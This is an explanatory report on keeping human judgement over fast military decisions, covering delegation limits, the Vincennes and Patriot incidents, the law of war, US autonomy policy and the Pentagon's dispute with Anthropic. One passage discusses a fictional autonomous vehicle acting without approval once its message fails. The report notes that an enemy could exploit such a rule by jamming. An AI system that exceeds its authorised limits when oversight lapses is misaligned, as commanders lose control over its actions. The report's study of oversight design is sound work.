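This approach ties up resources, because a spare headquarters does little until the first one fails and hidden units cannot guard the coast. Absorbing the first blows also means accepting deaths that a quicker response might have prevented. The approach works only for losses the defender can survive. If the allies can unload at only one harbour, its capture in the first hour could decide the campaign, so the defender has to protect it with actions that need no new decision.

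### Seventy-two hours in the strait

The defender now combines the six methods in one plan, which sorts its actions by the approval they need:

- **Approved beforehand:** units act at once, for example by shooting down incoming missiles or leaving a site after firing.
- **Triggered:** a duty officer checks that two separate sensors confirm the trigger, then issues a prepared order within five minutes.
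- **Commander:** the question goes to the commander and takes 60 minutes.

The commander keeps the decisions that are hard to reverse or could change the war, such as committing the reserve or striking the mainland. For simplicity, suppose each group's burst sinks four transports, the mines sink three in each crossing, and the defender loses no trucks as long as the plan works.

| Hour | What happens | Defender's response | Approval |
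|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles hit bases, radars and the main headquarters | Air defences fire, trucks leave their bases, and the second headquarters takes over | Beforehand |
| 1–2 | Attacker's launchers reload | Review the damage and keep the plan | Commander |
| 10 | 30 transports sail | Reserve packs and drives to the crossroads, arriving at hour 14 | Triggered |
| 14 | Fleet turns south | Arm the southern mines; groups fire at 14:05, 15:25 and 16:45 | Triggered |
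| 14–15 | Fleet keeps heading south | Judge that the landing is real and send the reserve south | Commander |
| 17 | Fleet has lost 15 ships and turns back | Trucks reload, mines go off, and the reserve returns to the crossroads | Beforehand |
| 19–20 | Attacker regroups | Choose new firing sites and move the decoys | Commander |
| 30 | Neutral convoy arrives | Authority to arm the mines expires | Beforehand |
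| 36–37 | Convoy has left | Renew the authority | Commander |
| 40 | 25 transports sail | Reserve gets ready to move | Triggered |
| 44 | Fleet turns north | Arm the northern mines; three more bursts follow | Triggered |
| 44–45 | Fleet keeps heading north | Send the reserve north | Commander |
| 48 | The ten remaining transports land troops with a day's ammunition | Reserve holds its positions around the beach | Beforehand |
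| 49–50 | Attacker prepares supply ships | Start the sequel: contain the landing and save the last missiles for the supply ships | Commander |
| 60 | Supply ships come within range | Fire the last three bursts | Triggered |
| 72 | Allied ships arrive as the landed troops run out of ammunition | Hand over the sea defence | Beforehand |

The commander makes six new decisions, which take six of the 72 hours. Two come during a crossing, and the plan leaves a full hour for each. The other four come while the attacker is reloading, regrouping or preparing its supply ships.

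The attacker decides 30 times faster throughout, but it uses much of that speed to strike empty firing sites and decoys. It still gets troops ashore. The defender succeeds because those troops arrive too late and with too few supplies to secure a foothold before help comes.

### When one assumption fails

The missile trucks are safe only if the attacker needs eight minutes to hit back. Suppose the attacker has kept armed drones above the island, unnoticed, since the first night. A drone detects a launch in half a minute, the software takes its usual two minutes to assign the target, and the drone's weapon takes another half minute to fall. The response now takes three minutes instead of eight, but a truck still needs five to get away.

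At 14:05 the first group fires all 16 missiles, which sink four transports as planned. By 14:08 the group has lost three of its four trucks. If no one changes the prepared orders, the other two groups will fire on schedule and probably lose three trucks each.

The planners have included a stop condition for this. If a group loses more than one truck, the authority for later bursts lapses and the question goes back to the commander. But the headquarters can handle only one new decision at a time, and it is busy with the reserve until 15:00. It then works on the trucks until 16:00, so the second group misses its turn to fire at 15:25. If the headquarters were free to start at 14:15, the decision would be ready at 15:15, in time for the second group.

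The commander then has two main options:

- **Fire both remaining groups before the landing.** They sink eight more transports, which brings the total to 15 with the mines, and the fleet turns back. The defender probably loses six more trucks and has three left for the next 56 hours.
- **Hold them back.** The defender keeps nine trucks, but 23 transports land at hour 18. The reserve has to contain a much larger force for 54 hours, instead of a small one for 24.

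If the drones stay, firing looks better on these numbers. Three trucks could sink only about three transports in the second crossing, and the mines another three, so 19 of the 25 would land. But they would land at hour 48, only a day before the allied ships are due. The choice is harder if those ships might be late, or if air defence crews think they can clear the drones by morning.

Without the stop condition, the groups would have fired anyway, with much the same result as the first option. The condition let the commander choose something else, but it delayed the second group by 40 minutes. One wrong assumption about the drones had created an extra decision in the busiest hour of the campaign. A better plan would have prepared a branch for heavy truck losses, or included a second planning team so that staff could work on two urgent questions at once.

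### Will a faster opponent learn to see through the plan?

Liikola and Blomvall think AI agents could replan a campaign continuously, and they expect such agents to learn from past operations and from the adversary's actions. They warn that an adaptive enemy can outmanoeuvre a force with static plans. An opponent that spots the defender's patterns in minutes might soon ignore the decoys, predict the bursts and find the triggers.

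The attacker's software would learn to reject some of the decoys. If it rejected two thirds of them, the 12 real trucks would stand among 12 convincing decoys instead of 36, and the attacker would need two missiles for each real truck instead of four.

But even with fast computers, the attacker cannot learn from events that have not happened. The defender fires only nine bursts in three days, and if it changes sites and timing after the first three, the attacker learns less from them about the other six. The attacker can run millions of simulations in the meantime, but they depend on guesses about how the defender behaves.

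The defender can also leave some choices to chance. If a group rolls a die to pick one of six equally good firing sites, an attacker who knows all its earlier choices still has only a one-in-six chance of guessing the next one. Finding six acceptable sites takes more preparation than finding a single best one. Liikola and Blomvall define tempo as a combination of speed and unpredictability, and a slow force can still compete by being unpredictable.

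The defender can also use what the attacker has learned to mislead it. The U.S. Army notes that a sequence of actions creates opportunities for deception once the enemy begins to expect a pattern. If the software has learned that decoys have cold engines, the defender can let its real trucks cool down before a drone passes. This will work until the attacker finds out which trucks were real, so the defender has to hide the results as well.

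The objection is stronger where the defender has few alternatives. The attacker may have watched the defender's exercises for years or stolen the plan. Even without this information, it could see from a map that a reserve covering two beaches will probably wait near the crossroads, and strike there between hours 14 and 15. To guard against this, the brigade would have to spread out along several roads, and would then take longer to set off.

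Triggers are another weakness. If the attacker learns that the defender uses three bursts whenever a fleet turns south, it can send old ferries with hardly anyone aboard. Three such feints would use up all nine of the defender's bursts before the real landing. Two sensors would confirm the trigger each time, because the ships would be real.

The defender can limit each trigger to a single use and require the commander to review the results before renewing it. The review takes an hour, but it does not delay the next burst because the trucks are reloading during that time.

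## Where can human judgement be placed when there is no time to approve each action?

In the plan for the island, the commander still exercises judgement over the missile bursts, before the enemy fleet sails. Armies have long relied on human subordinates in a similar way, and several recent proposals would extend the practice to machines.

### Mission command and its conditions

Suppose a commander orders a lieutenant to keep the enemy from crossing the river before dawn, so that the ferries can finish unloading, and forbids firing into the town. The lieutenant chooses where to put the guns. If the enemy appears at an unexpected ford, the lieutenant can move the guns without asking, because the commander explained what the defence was for.

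*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces this practice, mission command, to 19th-century Prussia, where long distances and faster movement had made it impossible for one headquarters to direct a whole battle. The article objects to NATO's description of it as central intent with "decentralised execution" because subordinates in mission command also make decisions. Even Russian commanders, who prefer detailed orders, leave the execution to others.

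*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) lists the Army's seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders that set a goal without fixing the method, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Disciplined initiative means acting without new orders but within the commander's purpose.

Machines meet some of these conditions better than others. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker judged that a machine could be competent and accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust, and he gave a mixed verdict on understanding, intent, orders and initiative. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) change all four mixed verdicts to yes, though they call a machine's understanding and initiative functional and bounded. They still answer no on mutual trust, because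 a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't trust the commander. They rely mainly on a fictional story about a vehicle that does these things well, so the new verdicts describe what such a machine would have to do and are not test results.

Shared understanding is the hardest condition to test. The lieutenant knows from years of training and ordinary life that an order to stop anyone crossing the river does not cover a family in a rowing boat. Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could give a machine its purpose and limits in much the same way, if the two shared points of reference. They want the Army to collect these reference points as data from exercises and decision games. No collection could include every case like the rowing boat, though a machine might still generalise correctly from the examples it has.

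Copies of one program may also all make the same mistake at the same time. If a hundred copies receive an ambiguous order, they may all misread it identically, whereas among a hundred lieutenants a few may misread it, each in their own way.

### Delegation in advance

A commander who cannot rely on a machine's common sense can limit what it is able to do. The force ferrying troops across the river could let a battery return fire automatically under an order like this:

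- **Target type:** only truck-mounted launchers that have just fired, confirmed by both a radar and a drone.
- **Area:** a marked zone on the far bank, excluding the strip along the ally's border and everything within 300 metres of an inhabited building.
- **Duration:** from 22:00 to 02:00, while the ferries are running.
- **Number:** three engagements, after which the battery stops until an officer has reviewed them.
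- **Return to a person:** the battery holds fire and asks if its sensors disagree or an unknown type of vehicle enters the zone.
- **Halt:** the battery's officer and the headquarters can each stop it, and it stops by itself if it loses contact with both.

The cap on engagements limits the harm from a repeated mistake. Suppose the software mistakes milk tankers for launchers. If the battery can fire once a minute and its officer needs ten minutes to notice the error, it could hit ten tankers. With the cap, it can hit three at most. If a rocket lands before the officer has understood the shot, the power to halt can save only the next target.

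The limits also expose the ferries to more rockets, because the battery will not fire at a launcher parked beside the farmhouse. The commander accepted that risk when drawing the zone. If the enemy notices and starts parking all its launchers beside farmhouses, the commander has to decide the next day whether to change the rule, send a drone crew to look at each site or stop the ferries.

Air defence units have delegated in this way for decades, as have ships with guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the American Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*: a semi-automatic mode with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode with a human on the loop. Patriot's makers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where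 there was little else to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, and the Army first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time to use semi-automatic mode.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times. The captain, not an automatic mode, made the decision to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows how little a person's approval can add when that person is given wrong information.

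The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. An operator picked up a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and reported a possible F-14. The code appeared only briefly and may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had to adjust the receiver's range setting by hand to keep it on the airliner. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. The aircraft did not answer any of the ship's radio warnings.

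In the half minute before the decision, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's data showed it climbing through about 12,000 feet. The senior air defence officer could have checked the report on the console in front of him but passed it to the captain as fact. Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator, convinced of an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

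The captain had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and for most of that time he was concentrating on the gunboats. Investigators thought that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's combat system. The system could not identify types of aircraft, so Kahn and colleagues go too far in claiming that it had identified the plane as civilian. Its data showed a climbing aircraft without the military code, which was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one.

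Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. The head of Central Command thought it "may have been pivotal", while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely to have settled the issue. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was no threat from its course, its lack of radar emissions and earlier flights, but was under less pressure because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides.

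The large screens in front of the Vincennes' captain did not show altitude in real time. The chairman recommended looking at a way to display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An engineer could have decided to include that information years earlier, with plenty of time to think.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The crews in the two Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq made the opposite mistake by trusting their system when it was wrong, and they shot down friendly aircraft.

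The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. FlightGlobal reports that the crew was newly trained and working on its own because some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit. According to Energy Daily, the battery also had no codes loaded for an identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The British inquiry partly blamed the software's general-purpose criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. They did not account for the fact that no Iraqi aircraft were flying, which made such an attack unlikely.

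Commanders then tried to add a chance to review each shot before it was fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the battery was in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

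After this, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Army had gone from too little human control to an approval step that might have stopped the system from doing its main job.

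*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine hit enemy missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The two mistakes amount to one per 20,500 sorties, but the error rate was high because there were only nine enemy missiles to shoot at. With 900 enemy missiles and the same two mistakes, it would have been about 0.2%. The board thought the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. A commander deciding whether to switch to automatic therefore needs to consider what else is flying that day as well as how good the software is.

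Training made matters worse. Patriot's operators had gradually become supervisors of an automatic system, a job that an Army general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But the Army still trained them mostly in fixed drills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

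The board's remedy was to give operators more control. Hawley supported that in 2007, along with better training, but by 2017 doubted that people could supervise such systems reliably at all. Hawley argues that if a crew lacks enough training, the force has a "de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require.

### Three proposals

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander prepares it before deployment with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They rehearse likely situations in a simulation that slows down fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speeds up slow ones, such as underwater drones that do almost nothing for weeks. The directive sets out the permitted missions, the conditions in which the system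 works, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It also covers safety procedures and the records the system must keep.

Once deployed, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions authorised for whichever scenario matches. Devitt considers it an advantage that the machine cannot depart from the directive. In a case nobody rehearsed, this is reassuring only if the directive requires a harmless action, such as stopping or returning. Devitt leaves the detailed rules to each country.

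Hepworth and colleagues would give the machine more freedom by replacing "meaningful human control", in which a person oversees a system directly and can intervene, with meaningful human command, in which a person sets the purpose and limits and the machine works out the rest. In their story, a driverless vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital and offers the commander three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a notification with a recommendation if leaving the route adds more than 5% to the journey.

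A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative one would want from a human subordinate. That is probably right for an ambulance, since the patient might die if it waited by the tree.

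The same rule would be dangerous in a weapon. If a machine gains freedom to act when it loses contact, an enemy can give it that freedom by jamming its radio. The order in the story is also ambiguous, because it requires the vehicle to notify the commander but doesn't specify whether to wait for an answer. A human driver might guess correctly, but an order for an armed machine has to state what the machine does when nobody replies. The right answer depends on how much harm stopping would do. A strike drone can usually turn back, whereas a missile defence battery that stops may leave a city exposed.

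The third proposal, synthesized command and control, comes from Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University. It combines humans in, on and near the loop, whose roles Annett (2026) describes in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*. A person in the loop approves steps that commit the force or risk escalation, a person on the loop supervises fast action, and a person near the loop shapes the goals and thresholds the machine works with. Authority moves between these positions as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change.

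"Near the loop" is the least settled of the three terms. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Annett and Giordano use it for a machine that works within a limited niche while people step in or back as needed. The essay argues that approving the final strike is too late, because software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. Annett and Giordano would instead build the commander's intent into the software from the start, through a weighting function that preserves slow-changing guidance, such as policy limits, and strengthens or weakens the machine's quick reactions according to the situation. The function is still an analogy with signal processing, and the essay gives no method for working out the weights a programmer would need, such as how much weight to give a hospital.

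*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes giving software more freedom to sort intelligence while still requiring immediate human approval to designate and engage each target. It accepts the resulting delay. It also calls for any anomaly to trigger an alert early enough for a person to respond before it does harm. This is a sensible aim for a surveillance drone but may be impossible when a missile is a minute away.

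### Sorting decisions by what can go wrong

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) suggest adjusting autonomy to risk and time. Humans would be more involved in high-risk situations, with compulsory checkpoints when escalation passes a set threshold, while urgent situations would allow more autonomy, with safeguards. These rules conflict when a decision is both high-risk and urgent.

It helps to split risk into whether anyone can undo the action, which was Elkus's test, and whether its effects can be contained. The time available is a third factor.

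| | Patching a network | Intercepting a missile | Striking a headquarters in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, by restoring the old version | No | No |
| Can its effects be contained? | Yes, if the patch goes out in stages | Mostly, if no other aircraft are near | Often not |
| Time to decide | Hours or days, sometimes less | Seconds or minutes | Usually hours or days |
| Main human decision | The stages and the exceptions | When and where the system may fire | The strike itself |

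Software can safely install most patches without human approval. Suppose a force has 10,000 computers and a patch turns out to disable them. If the software tries the patch on 100 machines first and waits an hour before continuing, the force temporarily loses 100 machines instead of 10,000. People should decide beforehand which machines need approval. Restarting an office computer does no lasting harm, but restarting a radar during an air raid might, even if the radar works perfectly ten minutes later.

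The missile is the risky and urgent case. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, and part of that time passes before the defender detects the launch. According to the slides, failing to shoot could kill thousands of people, whereas hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten.

If an interceptor always works and every life counts equally, shooting saves lives on average when

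p > F/(L + F)

where **p** is the chance that the track is a real missile, **L** is the number of people the missile would kill and **F** is the number who would die if the track were an aircraft. With 1,000 deaths against 10, the system should fire if the chance is above 1%. If the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold rises to about 22%. If the missile would probably kill only 20 people, it rises to 94%.

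Nobody can weigh these choices in the last minute, but a commander can make them in the morning by setting different thresholds for different areas, closing the air routes, or forbidding automatic fire while airliners are using them. The officer on duty can still order a halt, but after the Patriot shootdowns it would be unwise to rely on that as the main safeguard.

A person needs to approve the specific strike on the headquarters in the city. The building will normally still be there tomorrow, so the force loses little by checking who lives next door and how the enemy's ally would respond. If an officer at noon approves a strike for that night, a program watching the street could cancel it when a crowd gathers, but should have no authority to bring it forward.

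Human judgement is harder to exercise when the target is a commander who visits the headquarters for only 20 minutes. Staff can prepare the legal and political questions beforehand and leave one officer to decide whether the conditions for a strike hold. If that officer can't decide in time, the force doesn't strike. It loses an opportunity, but that is usually easier to recover from than a mistaken strike on a block of flats.

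### Can anyone foresee the case that matters?

The most serious objection to deciding in advance is that war produces situations nobody planned for. Devitt, who proposes deciding in advance, herself notes that much medical research has found that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations beforehand rarely cover what happens. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions whose behaviour they can plan for, which is impossible with a dying patient. Her reply works for a torpedo in an empty stretch of sea but is less convincing for a drone over a town.

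The Patriot battery that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 is a military example. People had decided in advance how the system would identify an anti-radiation missile on radar, but their criteria did not fit the war in which the Patriot crew used them.

Supporters of advance judgement answer that a late approval is no better if the person giving it does not understand the situation. The captain of the Vincennes approved a shot based on a false report, and people approved a strike on a school in Minab based on an outdated file. These cases support the supporters' answer, but it shows only that both methods can fail. If planners cannot foresee the important cases and a person on the spot has no time to understand them, a force can also decline to delegate the task.

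Some limits depend less on foresight than others. A rule for recognising launchers works only if its author anticipated vehicles that could be mistaken for them, such as milk tankers. A limit of three shots in a marked zone before 02:00 reduces the damage even from mistakes that nobody foresaw. It would not have saved the Tornado, however, because the first shot was the mistaken one.

A person on the spot also has current information that the planner lacks. That person may be unable to review a whole target file in 20 seconds but could answer a narrow question, such as whether anyone has moved into the farmhouse since yesterday. Some of this information arrives hours before it is needed. An officer who knew in the morning that no Iraqi aircraft were flying could have told every Patriot battery to doubt any anti-radiation missile it reported that day. Commanders can therefore renew a delegation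 every few hours, or whenever conditions change.

Rehearsal can expose more of the gaps. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises" (quoted in Hawley). The people who write a directive could test it the same way, by having a separate team invent situations they have not seen and checking what the machine does.

### Does AI move decisions up to senior commanders?

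Mission command developed partly because generals could not see what was happening at the front. Now a general may be able to watch through a platoon's own drone while software suggests what the platoon should do. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a prediction from the 1990s that "Mission Command will have died with the last non-digital company command."

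*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* does not treat this centralisation as inevitable. It argues that commanders should adjust the degree of centralisation to suit the mission, and that Western forces, with their tradition of delegating, are well placed to use AI to help junior leaders. This is plausible, but the tradition may not hold when a senior officer has a live picture of events and will be blamed if something goes wrong. After the F/A-18 shootdown, authority moved up to the Air Force within the same campaign.

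Central control can also waste the time that AI saves. Suppose a general starts deciding questions for 100 units. If each unit raises two questions an hour and each question takes three minutes, the general faces 600 minutes of decisions every hour, enough work for ten generals. The units would wait in a queue while their software produced more options.

Delegating decisions in advance can also centralise them. If a headquarters writes one directive for every armed vehicle in a division, its lawyers and engineers settle questions that lieutenants used to settle on the ground. A lieutenant may know the family in a nearby farmhouse but have no way to pass that information to the machine. A study of US military cadets cited by Hepworth and colleagues suggests that soldiers might dislike this arrangement. The cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed machines than in teams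 where machines directed people.

One remedy is to let local commanders tighten a directive but not loosen it. The lieutenant could add the farmhouse to the protected area or switch the battery off at once, but would need permission to extend its fire towards the ally's border. Headquarters would still decide whether to take risks that could widen the war, while the lieutenant could act on local information that headquarters lacks.

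## What do law and policy require when time is short?

A commander who sets a machine's limits in advance is still planning attacks, and the law of war applies to that planning. The main rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The article begins with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must also:

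- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian or something with special protection, such as a hospital
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it
- refrain from the attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it.

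The word "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify and to take precautions, but not the duty to refrain. Lack of time can therefore excuse a shorter check, but not an attack that already looks excessive to the person ordering it. The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. An officer who runs out of time before resolving such a doubt should not attack.

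China and Russia are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran never ratified it. The United States nonetheless accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023, its Law of War Manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### How much checking is feasible?

When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined feasible as "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. The American manual lists considerations such as the risk to the force and its mission, the likely benefit to civilians, and the time, resources or money a precaution requires.

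Military lawyers who read the duty this way judge commanders by the information the commanders had at the time. They often cite Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the Finnmark charge in 1948 because he could honestly have thought the destruction urgent.

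In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, advises commanders with even slight doubt to ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. The ICRC accepts that circumstances matter but objects to counting the success of military operations among them, because a commander could use such a broad consideration to neglect the duty altogether.

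A few seconds can matter in a strike. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge in Serbia's Grdelica gorge with a guided bomb. A passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight, and the bomb hit it. The aircraft then attacked the bridge again and hit the train a second time. The two attacks killed at least ten people.

A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed the case in 2000. It considered the bridge a legitimate target and found no basis for investigating the first bomb, because the person guiding it had very little time to recognise the train. The members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless, but recommended against an investigation.

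### When a force creates its own time pressure

Suppose software proposes 3,600 targets and a headquarters wants its ten reviewers to decide on them all within an hour. Each reviewer then has ten seconds per target, a limit set by the headquarters and not by the enemy.

Less checking is feasible for an officer at a screen who has ten seconds than for one who has ten minutes. But Article 57 also binds the people who plan attacks, and when the headquarters set the pace, it could have assigned more reviewers or asked for fewer targets. It makes sense to judge that choice by the circumstances at the time, perhaps weeks earlier and not under fire. The Yugoslavia committee's report supports this reading, since it held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets, which has to be done in advance.

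Whether pace justifies a shorter review should depend on what the force would lose by taking longer over that particular target. A military lawyer could argue that pace is itself a military consideration, because hitting many launchers on the first night may save a city from their missiles, and that the law does not require a force to employ every reviewer it could afford. This argument is strong for launchers that will scatter by morning, but weak for a building, such as the school in Minab, that would have been in the same place a week later.

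No international court appears to have settled what the law requires when time is short. A state can breach Article 57 without anyone committing a war crime, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge. A commander who merely set too fast a pace is therefore unlikely to face trial, so the force's own policies have to provide much of the practical restraint.

### Directive 3000.09

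The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That wording does not require a person to approve each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor mentions a "human in the loop". The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them.

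The directive exempts supervised systems from the senior review if they defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. The deputy secretary can also waive that review for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. Any autonomous weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

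On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (described in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording, including "appropriate levels of human judgment", remains the best guide to the policy.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, worried that a rushed update might shorten testing or limit human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so it is hard for outsiders to know what a revision would change in practice.

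Another problem is that the directive covers only weapon systems, so a decision-support system such as Maven probably falls outside it, even though Maven helped select thousands of targets in Iran. CSIS proposes treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update to the existing definitions.

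Congress may also set rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define it as requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected its targets. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

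### What the January strategy changed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 changed how software reaches the troops more than how they use it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe two main measures. A Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, and the department must adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release.

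Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were worth removing, but doubt that the Pentagon can evaluate models fast enough to meet the 30-day target. NSPM-11 repeats that target and calls for reliable, controllable AI, but it names no office to check for those qualities and directs no money to the work. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that the deadline could backfire, because operators may come to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and stop using it.

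The board cannot waive the law of war, but it might in principle be able to waive the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is department policy. The Senate committee proposes making those requirements statute, which would prevent the board from waiving them.

In January Hegseth also ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association sees the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its own earlier restraints as well.

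### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic would not accept that term. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, the company had loosened its conditions for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to all lawful uses, and it refused. On 3 March, days into the Iran campaign in which Claude was helping to select targets, Hegseth formally declared the model a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

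The Pentagon feared that Claude might fail when the military needed it. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it has no back door or remote "kill switch".

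Anthropic says it set the weapons limit because AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which it denied.

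Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split on whether the designations were lawful. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the statute does not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

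Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The designation stands for now, and the request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

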